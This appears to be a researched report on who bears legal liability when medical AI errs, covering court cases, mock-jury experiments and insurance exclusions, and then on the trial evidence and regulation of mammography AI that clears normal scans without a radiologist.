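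*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had the opposite outcome. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The catheter had premarket approval, which requires the maker to build the device as the FDA approved it. The Court ruled by eight votes to one that a state jury could not demand a different design or label, since that would add to the federal requirements. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules and state law forbids the same conduct, for example if it sold a version that the agency never approved. They can't sue merely because a company failed to file something with the FDA.

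Accounts of pre-emption sometimes confuse clearance with premarket approval. Stanford HAI refers to devices that the FDA has "cleared", but Lohr's pacemaker was cleared and her claims were not pre-empted. Hardly any AI devices have premarket approval, so very few makers can rely on *Riegel*. The Supreme Court has not ruled on pre-emption for De Novo devices such as LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye test. Their makers could argue that the FDA's special controls are the kind of specific requirements that block state claims. The 1976 law doesn't protect makers of software that isn't legally a device, including most AI scribes.

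Companies that take the easier 510(k) route therefore give up some legal protection. Newer mammography software cleared this way, for example, lacks the protection that R2's ImageChecker had. This makes some sense, because a company that has shown the regulator less should face more liability in court. But the arrangement works only if patients can win such cases, and there is little evidence that they can.

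Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) lists pre-emption and the duty to warn after sale among the doctrines that software updates may test. Suppose a company retrains an approved program under a change control plan and the new version misses more cancers. The company would argue that the FDA approved the version by approving the plan, and a patient whose cancer was missed would answer that the FDA never reviewed that version. The learned intermediary rule is also uncertain. It usually requires a maker to warn the doctor and not the patient, which fits badly when patients use the software themselves.

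### What courts have decided

Court decisions on medical AI are still scarce. Stanford HAI's researchers reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software, including injuries outside health care. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 experts still saw few established precedents in fields such as radiology. Most of the useful rulings concern older software. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, a patient sued the maker of a system that hospitals use to enter medical orders. The law firm Crowell & Moring treats the case as a guide for AI in medical products.

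The most informative case is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Albertville for a heart check after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed a screening programme from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result normal or abnormal. Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal. He collapsed less than three weeks after a nurse practitioner went through the report with him, and an autopsy found an inherited heart condition different from his father's. According to the court's opinion, reproduced in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before Sampson died.

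Sampson's widow sued the developer, HeartWise, as well as the clinic and its two doctors. HeartWise won on the negligence claim. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains that the licence made the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the developer owed no duty of care on those points. Sampson had not signed the licence, but it left his family with one fewer party to hold responsible.

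However, the court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's statements about its programme. HeartWise had promised in a brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court also sent the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors back to the lower court, which had dismissed them before they were properly in front of it. A developer can therefore limit its responsibility for a diagnosis by contract, but its advertising may bring some of that responsibility back. The software applied fixed protocols, so the case gives little guidance on programs that learn from data.

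### What mock juries do

Because there are so few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Its 1,334 participants were given invented cases in which a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants read one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and its error rate was either given or left out.

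Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* and Bettelheim report these results for the brain bleed.

| What the participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

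The radiologist missed the same abnormality on the same scan in every version, but blame rose by 17 points when an AI had caught it. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. The AI's agreement with the radiologist had a much smaller effect, lowering blame from 56% to 50%. That difference could easily be chance, since no version had more than about 270 participants.

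Fewer participants blamed the radiologist for contradicting the AI if they saw how often the AI was wrong. That information should count, because most of an AI's warnings can be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and a program has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 18 of the bleeds and also 98 scans without one, so 84% of its warnings are false. A radiologist who dismisses a warning would usually be right, but a juror who knows only that this warning was correct is unlikely to realize that. Developers publish these figures inconsistently, and the share of false warnings depends on how common bleeds are at the hospital, so a defence lawyer may not be able to get the figure that applies.

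A second study by the same group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, compared two ways for a radiologist to work with AI. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a bleed that the AI had flagged. For about half of them, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. For the rest, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint version, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice.

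The 22-point gap is too large to be luck, though with groups this size the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. Its cause is less clear, because the second radiologist both spent more effort and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the study can't separate the two effects. The study also did not test the reverse case, in which the AI misses the bleed, as AJMC (2026) points out. The FDA prescribed the same routine of reading before switching on the software for CAD, so the practice has a medical justification too, but it uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

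### Standard and unusual treatment

The Brown experiments concern diagnosis, but Tobia and colleagues tested a treatment decision, using a scenario by Price, Gerke and Cohen. A patient has ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is worse off whichever dose they receive. About 2,000 American adults took part in March 2020, and the researchers kept 1,356 after removing those who failed comprehension checks or had other problems. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

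*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated this in the United States and extended it to Germany. It included 248 German doctors as well as the public, because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion often settles the case.

| Average rating out of 7 | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
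|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises standard dose, doctor accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI advises unusual dose, doctor accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI advises unusual dose, doctor gives standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| AI advises standard dose, doctor gives unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group was harshest on the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose, going against both custom and the AI. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the groups judged accepting and refusing it about equally acceptable. This is evidence against the concern that malpractice law punishes doctors for taking unorthodox advice from software. The German doctors were more lenient overall and saw no difference between accepting standard and unusual advice.

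Tobia and colleagues predicted that the pressure to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. In the American ratings, however, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Different recruitment may explain some of the drop, and the second survey is three years old, but the drop is a reason not to assume that juries will defer more to AI each year.

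### What the experiments can't show

Unlike jurors, people who read a page of text online hear no expert witnesses, no cross-examination and no lawyer explaining that most of the program's warnings are false, and they don't have to persuade eleven other people. In the Brown study, 56% sided with the patient even without AI, whereas doctors win most malpractice trials. The percentages therefore predict verdicts poorly, and the differences between the versions are more informative.

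The scenarios also start after the hardest parts of a lawsuit. The patient has already suffered harm, and in the German and American study the participants knew that the treatment had caused it. Real patients have to prove this, and first they have to find out that an AI was involved. *Radiologist burnout*, a journal article about AI's effects on the profession, notes that some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer can see that the software marked the tumour. Other hospitals may not have kept the warning. Most cases also settle before trial, but lawyers consider what a jury might do when they negotiate, so even a rough idea of jurors' reactions can change the settlement amount.

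### The incentive for a doctor who disagrees

Doctors who expect to lose a lawsuit will change their behaviour even if that expectation is wrong. Radiologists already have reason to worry about lawsuits. In a 30-year analysis of nearly 400,000 claims, 71% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 28% in other specialties, and the average payment in recent radiology cases was $344,197, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*.

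When a radiologist accepts a false AI warning, the patient has another scan, some anxiety and a bill, but hardly ever sues. Rejecting a true warning may lead to the patient's death, and the record will show that the AI was right. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." In the head-scan example, a radiologist who follows every warning orders 98 follow-ups that turn out to be unnecessary to avoid any chance of dismissing one of 18 real bleeds. Some of those follow-ups would be sensible medicine anyway, but the risk of a lawsuit encourages radiologists to order them whether or not they are.

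Keeping a doctor in the process is useful because the doctor can overrule the software, but the law makes overruling it riskier for the doctor than agreeing. The CAD experiments showed automation bias, a tendency to accept the program's answer. Fear of a lawsuit strengthens this bias when the program raises a warning, but doesn't make doctors look harder when it finds nothing. It would help if doctors wrote down their reason for each override and hospital policy supported those who did.

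### Who will insure it

A diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed can be covered by neither a doctor's malpractice policy nor a manufacturer's product liability policy. Some malpractice policies now exclude such diagnoses. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* quotes standard wording that limits cover to readings a licensed physician has reviewed and adds that "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". The insurer Berkley has an exclusion called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". Wording aimed at unsupervised software leaves assistive AI insured, but a truly absolute exclusion could also deny cover to a doctor who used AI and checked its answer.

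Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that many businesses have not checked theirs. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Brokers earn money by selling cover, so Doyle has a financial interest in the issue, but a doctor could still discover an exclusion only after being sued.

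The risk that one fault will cause many claims at once gives insurers a better reason for caution than unfamiliarity does. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a $344,000 claim. It expects about ten claims a year, costing $3.4 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the clinics instead run the same program, with a 1% chance a year that a fault injures one patient at every clinic, the average cost is the same, but in the bad year the insurer owes $344 million. It has to hold far more money in reserve or refuse the business, so a program could be harder to insure than the doctors it replaces even if it is safer.

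A manufacturer can take on the risk. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye test formerly known as IDx-DR, has product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the algorithm's mistakes. This indemnity holds only if the clinic used the device exactly as its FDA label prescribes. It doesn't apply if a nurse screens a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy, which the label rules out. Nor does it apply if the software gives the right answer and nobody books the specialist appointment, since that isn't the algorithm's error. The label's conditions are reasonable and easy to check for a narrow test, but a program that reads any chest scan would need a much longer list.

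Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers its AI, so at least one insurer was willing to cover autonomous prescription renewals. The pilot is a favourable case because it has a fixed list of drugs and physicians check the early prescriptions. Anderson told Tanner that this may be a sign that technology companies are accepting some shared liability. Hospitals and the leading AI developers have agreed on little so far. Anderson described a standoff over who controls AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and who is responsible for them.

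### European rules on software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI that a company supplies as an online service. American courts are still arguing about whether product liability law covers software. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) expects it to make claims against manufacturers easier in most respects.

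A European patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when a technology such as AI is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control.

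HeartWise would have had a harder time defending itself under these rules. A company can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, and a mistake by someone else, such as the doctor, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer can try to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital afterwards. Regulatory approval does not block a claim, as it can under *Riegel*. Manufacturers still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit it.

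The directive doesn't cover the doctor's own negligence, which remains a matter of national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring claims based on fault, including claims against those who use AI. If a patient showed that a hospital had broken a relevant duty, such as an obligation to supervise the system, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European patient may now find it easier to sue the maker of a faulty program than a hospital that ignored the instructions for using it, roughly the reverse of the position in the United States.

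American legislators have done less. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would define AI systems as products under federal law, but Lanphear considers it unlikely to pass.

### Does liability make anyone more careful?

The usual argument for liability is that people take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause. This works best when the party that pays is the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which for a software fault is normally the developer.

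Suppose a program reads a million scans a year, and a fault in it leads to 20 injuries that cost $344,000 each, or about $6.9 million in total. The developer could fix the fault for $2 million. Doctors can't fix it, but they could catch the errors by spending two extra minutes on each scan, or about 33,000 hours in total. At a radiologist's average pay of $520,000 a year, that would cost around $8.7 million, more than the injuries. If doctors and hospitals pay every claim, the developer saves money by leaving the fault alone. It would pay for the repair if it expected to bear about 30% of the claims.

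Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators because they see the human as being in control, Bettelheim reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026). The AMA argues that physicians don't control much of how companies build and deploy AI, according to Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). In November 2026 the AMA asked for laws that would protect doctors who use AI as intended, require AI companies to carry liability insurance, and make hospitals and insurers responsible if they force doctors to use a harmful product, Bettelheim reports. It also objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026).

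The AMA represents the doctors who would benefit from its plan, and one part of that plan, protecting doctors from liability, is dangerous without the others. In *Sampson*, the developer avoided liability for negligence because the doctors had the final say. If a state protected the doctors as well and changed nothing else, an injured patient might have no one to sue. Broad protection would also give doctors less reason to check the software. A better rule would make doctors liable for what they control, such as ignoring an obvious error or using a program on the wrong patients, and the developer liable for the rest.

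Contracts can shift some of the cost without new laws. Stanford HAI advises health care organisations to negotiate their licences with developers carefully. A large hospital chain can demand an indemnity like the one from Digital Diagnostics, but a small practice usually has to accept the standard terms.

Making developers liable for errors may keep useful products off the market. If a program prevents 100 missed cancers but causes 10 new ones, the 10 patients can sue, while the 100 never learn that they benefited. A company that has to pay for the new errors and earns nothing extra for the ones it prevents may decide not to sell the program. Strict liability discourages sales more than negligence does, because the company pays even when it was careful. Insurance can spread the cost if an insurer is willing to offer it.

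Liability is a much weaker threat than the calculation above suggests, because most injured patients never claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. At that rate, the 20 injuries would produce less than one claim every two years, and even a fully liable developer would have no financial reason to spend $2 million on the fault. Stored AI findings may make claims more common, and one faulty program could give many patients the same case against one company. But somebody first has to notice that the injuries have a common cause, which is hard to see from individual lawsuits.

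## Mammography AI that works in trials and where it may be used

Liability is hardest to settle when no doctor looked at the case. In September 2026 Vara, a company in Berlin, received European certification for software that reports some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The older CAD software spread across the United States on weak evidence because Congress paid for it. The newer generation of mammography AI, which includes Vara's software, has done well in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women and in ordinary clinics, but few screening programmes use it in all the ways researchers have tested.

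### From marks to scores

CAD marked suspicious spots but did not indicate which ones mattered. Newer programs use deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from huge numbers of images, and also rate how suspicious a finding is. Jonas Muff, chief executive of Vara, says the older products' recurring problem was too many false alarms.

The newer programs also score the whole examination. A screening programme can use the score to decide how much human attention each mammogram gets. In European programmes, which use double reading, there are several ways to do this:

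- One radiologist reads the low-scoring mammograms and two read the rest.
- The software replaces the second radiologist on every mammogram.
- The software acts as a safety net, with a warning only when a radiologist is about to clear a mammogram that it rates as highly suspicious.
- The software clears the lowest-scoring mammograms and nobody reads them.

These options save different amounts of work. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled the research and concluded that sorting mammograms by risk consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing the number of cancers found. Replacing the second reader may save less, because someone has to settle every disagreement between the software and the remaining radiologist.

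### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a program that scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Transpara also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

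About 90% of the women in the AI group had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is about 1,100 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The interim results, from the first 80,033 women, showed a 44% cut in reading work.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the number of cancers found at screening.

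| Result | Double reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but that could be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded. A similar trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have a good chance of proving that a 12% fall was real. A British trial of AI as the second reader is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Britain screens women every three years, so more interval cancers should appear, which makes a difference easier to detect.

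The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here counts only interval cancers, those that surface before the next screening round, as misses. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. So only about one in seven of the extra cancers corresponds to an avoided interval cancer, though chance could have made that share look smaller or larger than it is.

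The other extra cancers would have been caught at the next screening round, surfaced years later, or never caused any trouble. Finding the last kind is overdiagnosis, and the woman may have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy. The next screening round should help to distinguish these possibilities. If the AI group then has clearly fewer cancers than the other group, the software was finding them earlier, and if not, overdiagnosis becomes more likely.

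*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But many overdiagnosed cancers would look the same, so these features can't show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Two other results are more reassuring. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for DCIS, the early form most often linked to overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the worrying kinds, with 38 larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48 in the other group.

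MASAI tested one product in one country, and the product has changed since. When researchers ran two versions of it on Norwegian mammograms, the newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, and the older version, which MASAI used, to 87.1%. This is an improvement, but a score of 10 no longer picks out the same women. A programme that adopts the trial's rule with today's software would have to check how many women now score above and below the cutoff.

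### PRAIM in ordinary German clinics

PRAIM was larger than MASAI and closer to everyday practice, but it was not randomized. It followed 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The second author, Stefan Bunk, co-founded Vara, whose software the study tested.

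In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and the group decides whether to call the woman back. Vara's software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal and applied a "safety net" to the roughly 1.5% it rated most suspicious. Each radiologist chose whether to use the software for each examination. The AI group consisted of the women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used it.

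Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6%. They called back about the same share of women, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

The safety net warned radiologists about 2,233 mammograms in the AI group, or one woman in 117. They changed their minds on 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. About one warning in eleven therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, which is good reason to take them seriously. With the older CAD software, radiologists had to dismiss thousands of false marks for each extra cancer found. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were also right.

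PRAIM's weak point is that radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. Some used Vara's viewer for mammograms the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. This put easier cases in the AI group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to give more weight to examinations that were equally likely to be in either group.

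The adjustment changes the result considerably. Before adjustment, the figures were 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and 44.5 callbacks against 38.4, so AI appears to give a small gain in detection with 16% more callbacks. The researchers had a good reason to adjust, and their method found almost no effect in a dummy comparison where there should have been none. But the adjusted result still depends on whether they correctly identified why radiologists chose the software, a problem that a randomised trial does not have.

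Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM than in MASAI. DCIS made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, rising from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Radiologists with AI also found slightly fewer of the most aggressive invasive tumours, 0.6 per 1,000 against 0.8, but a difference that small in one of many subgroups may also be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the extra detection prevents interval cancers.

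### Software that clears mammograms alone

Vara announced its new certificate on September 2, 2026. It covers what the company calls autonomous triage. According to Vara (2026), the software can report a clearly normal examination with no radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination. The certificate applies only to organised screening, so it does not cover examining a woman who has found a lump. Under European rules, selling a device of this risk class (IIb) requires a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software* reported that Vara obtained one in 2025 for software that acts as an independent second reader.

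The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the study behind the certificate, measured radiologists working with the software, not the software working alone. PRAIM only estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and callbacks 15% lower.

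The calculation is believable because radiologists found so few cancers among those mammograms. The software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists called back 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 7,700 examinations. There may have been more, because the study could not have counted a cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on an unclassified one, and may have trusted the tag too much.

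A Spanish trial of about 31,000 women tested the idea directly, using another company's software. Radiologists read every mammogram in the usual way, and the researchers compared the result with a second strategy in which the software cleared the low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Institut national du cancer (2026) reports that the second strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised callbacks by 14.8%, more than the researchers had set as acceptable. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of callbacks that turned out to be cancer held steady. The extra callbacks must have come from the examinations that radiologists still read, so the trial gives little reason to fear letting software clear the low-risk ones.

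### How the monitoring works

Vara credits its monitoring system, ATMON, as much as its AI for the certificate. ATMON sets each site's operating point, the score below which the software calls a mammogram normal. It then tracks changes in the X-ray machines, software faults, daily performance signals, and the rates of callbacks and cancers found. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every mammogram.

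Some of these signals reveal a problem much faster than others. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, or 500 a week. If the software normally tags 57% of exams as normal and a new X-ray machine raises that to 67%, the change would stand out within a week. A 20% drop in cancer detection would take more than half a year to show clearly, because the site finds only about 13 cancers a month and that number varies by three or four by chance.

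Cancers that the software wrongly clears take the longest to find, because nobody looks at those mammograms. They are found when the woman notices a lump or at her next screening, which in Germany is two years later. ATMON should therefore be good at catching a sudden fault that affects many images, but poor at catching a slow failure on one uncommon type of tumour. A programme could cover part of that gap by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms, but the sample would have to be large because only one in several thousand would show a cancer.

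Even so, this is more than the FDA's general rules require, and the American College of Radiology has long asked for continuous monitoring after deployment.

Vara also presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, requires for high-risk systems. That category includes AI in medical devices like Vara's, but the EU has postponed the requirements for such devices until August 2, 2028, according to The Next Web. So regulators don't yet have to decide whether ATMON, a program that monitors another program and calls in a radiologist when something looks wrong, counts as human oversight.

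### Permission to sell and permission to use

A European certificate lets Vara sell the software but doesn't require any screening programme to use it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* notes that use is subject to national guidelines. Muff does not expect programmes to switch soon.

Vara says that more than half of Germany's national screening programme already runs on its software, though its documents give different figures for the exact share. But the programme follows a binding guideline under which two radiologists read each mammogram. G-BA (2026) explains that the Federal Joint Committee, in which doctors, hospitals and health insurers decide what public insurance covers, sets the nationwide rules in its cancer-screening directive. Until those rules change, German clinics can use the software to assist radiologists but can't let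 it clear mammograms alone.

German rules are looser outside the national programme. QuaMaDi, a regional scheme in Schleswig-Holstein, also gives each mammogram a second, independent reading, and since July 2025 it has allowed AI to do that reading, according to the insurer AOK (2025).

Germany may soon have more mammograms to read. G-BA's *Beschlussentwurf des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie (KFE-RL)* (2026), a draft for a decision on October 15, would lower the starting age for screening from 50 to 45. The extra work would strengthen the case for saving radiologists' time, but PRAIM included no women under 50, so it did not test how well the software sorts their mammograms.

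Other places have gone further with assistive use. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* lists the Danish Capital Region's screening programme, Hungary and some American clinics as users of AI. In the Danish region, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after the programme introduced AI, and callbacks fell by about a fifth. These figures compare two periods, so other changes in the programme may explain part of the gain.

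### One reader and a federal law

The 44% reduction in reading workload in MASAI came almost entirely from dropping the second radiologist for most women. American screening normally has only one reader, so an American clinic that copied the Swedish method would not reduce its workload, and it would need an extra reader for the women whom the AI scored 10.

AI could still improve accuracy at an American clinic. The best guide is AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each screening mammogram, as in the United States. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that Korean radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and that callbacks did not change significantly. American radiologists call back far more women than Swedish ones do, so the effect on American callbacks is harder to predict.

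An American clinic could save reading time only by letting the software clear mammograms alone, which federal law forbids. Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires mammography facilities to hold a federal certificate, and the quality standards for that certificate require a certified physician to interpret the mammograms and sign a written report. Only Department of Veterans Affairs facilities are exempt from this law.

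eCFR's *Quality standards* sets out who counts as an interpreting physician. The physician needs a state medical licence, certification or at least three months of formal training in mammography, 60 hours of education in the subject and 240 supervised readings. After that, the physician must read at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified. This last rule could cause trouble even if Congress changed the law. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms in two years would read only about 860 if software cleared 57% of them, and would lose the qualification.

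This obstacle is separate from the FDA's device rules. Ridley reported that the class the FDA created in 2020 for detection software covers only products that are "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". A company that wanted to sell a product like Vara's in the United States would need a new authorisation, and even with one, its customers couldn't use the product.

### Women who pay for the AI themselves

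Assistive use is legal in the United States, and the FDA has cleared the software that MASAI tested. The bundled mammography fee limits this use, and some clinics charge the patient instead. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, has offered an AI review for about $40.

In December 2024 researchers at DeepHealth, RadNet's software subsidiary, presented results from about 747,000 women at ten practices that offered AI for a fee. About 36% paid, and their cancer detection rate was 43% higher than that of the women who declined. The researchers attributed about half of the difference to AI and the rest to higher-risk women being more likely to pay.

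If AI finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, as in PRAIM, a fee of $40 per woman comes to $40,000 per extra cancer. An insurer might well consider that worth paying, or might first want to know how many of those cancers were overdiagnosed. When the patient pays, nobody has to answer that question, and she can't answer it herself when deciding whether to pay.

### The argument over New York's hospitals

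On March 25, 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the country's largest public hospital system, told a panel that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". He proposed that AI read images first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. He expected major savings and better access to breast screening, and asked the other hospital executives why they shouldn't push New York State to change its rules.

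A change in New York's rules would not be enough for mammograms, because the physician requirement is in federal law. That law doesn't cover ordinary X-rays, so Katz's plan could go further with them, but the trials described here provide no evidence about those.

David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, supported Katz, saying that when his system's AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. If 50 women in 10,000 have cancer, that means missing about 6% of the cancers, which would be excellent. But in MASAI, about 16 women in 10,000 developed an interval cancer even after a radiologist and AI had read their mammograms. Lubarsky's figure may leave out cancers that appear later, and the report doesn't include how his hospitals counted missed cancers.

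Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, said that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". For mammograms, this goes beyond the evidence. The Spanish trial found more cancers when software cleared the low-risk examinations. But two radiologists read the remaining mammograms in Spain, while under Katz's plan probably only one would, and no trial described here has tested that arrangement.

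Jack Brunner, the radiology director of Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned the savings. He says in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* that radiology staff cost less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save under $92 million a year, less than 8% of the system's expected $1.2 billion deficit. This is a strong argument against the claim that AI could rescue a hospital's finances, but it doesn't address Katz's point about access, since a hospital that can't hire enough radiologists has a shortage whatever they cost.

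In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk -- it moves it to patients*, Rishi Seth, a radiologist at the software company Rad AI, argues that vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so if a hospital removed the radiologist, it would be unclear who was accountable. His company sells tools to radiologists and so benefits if they stay, but the exclusions in malpractice policies show that the gap in accountability he describes is real.

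### The gate that binds in each country

| Place | Readers per mammogram | AI's role so far | What decides the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Two | Sorted women into single or double reading in MASAI | The regions that run and pay for screening |
| Germany | Two | Assists radiologists in much of the programme | The national screening rules |
| Britain | Two | On trial as the second reader | The national programme, once the trial reports |
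| United States, AI as an assistant | One | Some clinics use it, and some charge the patient | Payment by insurers |
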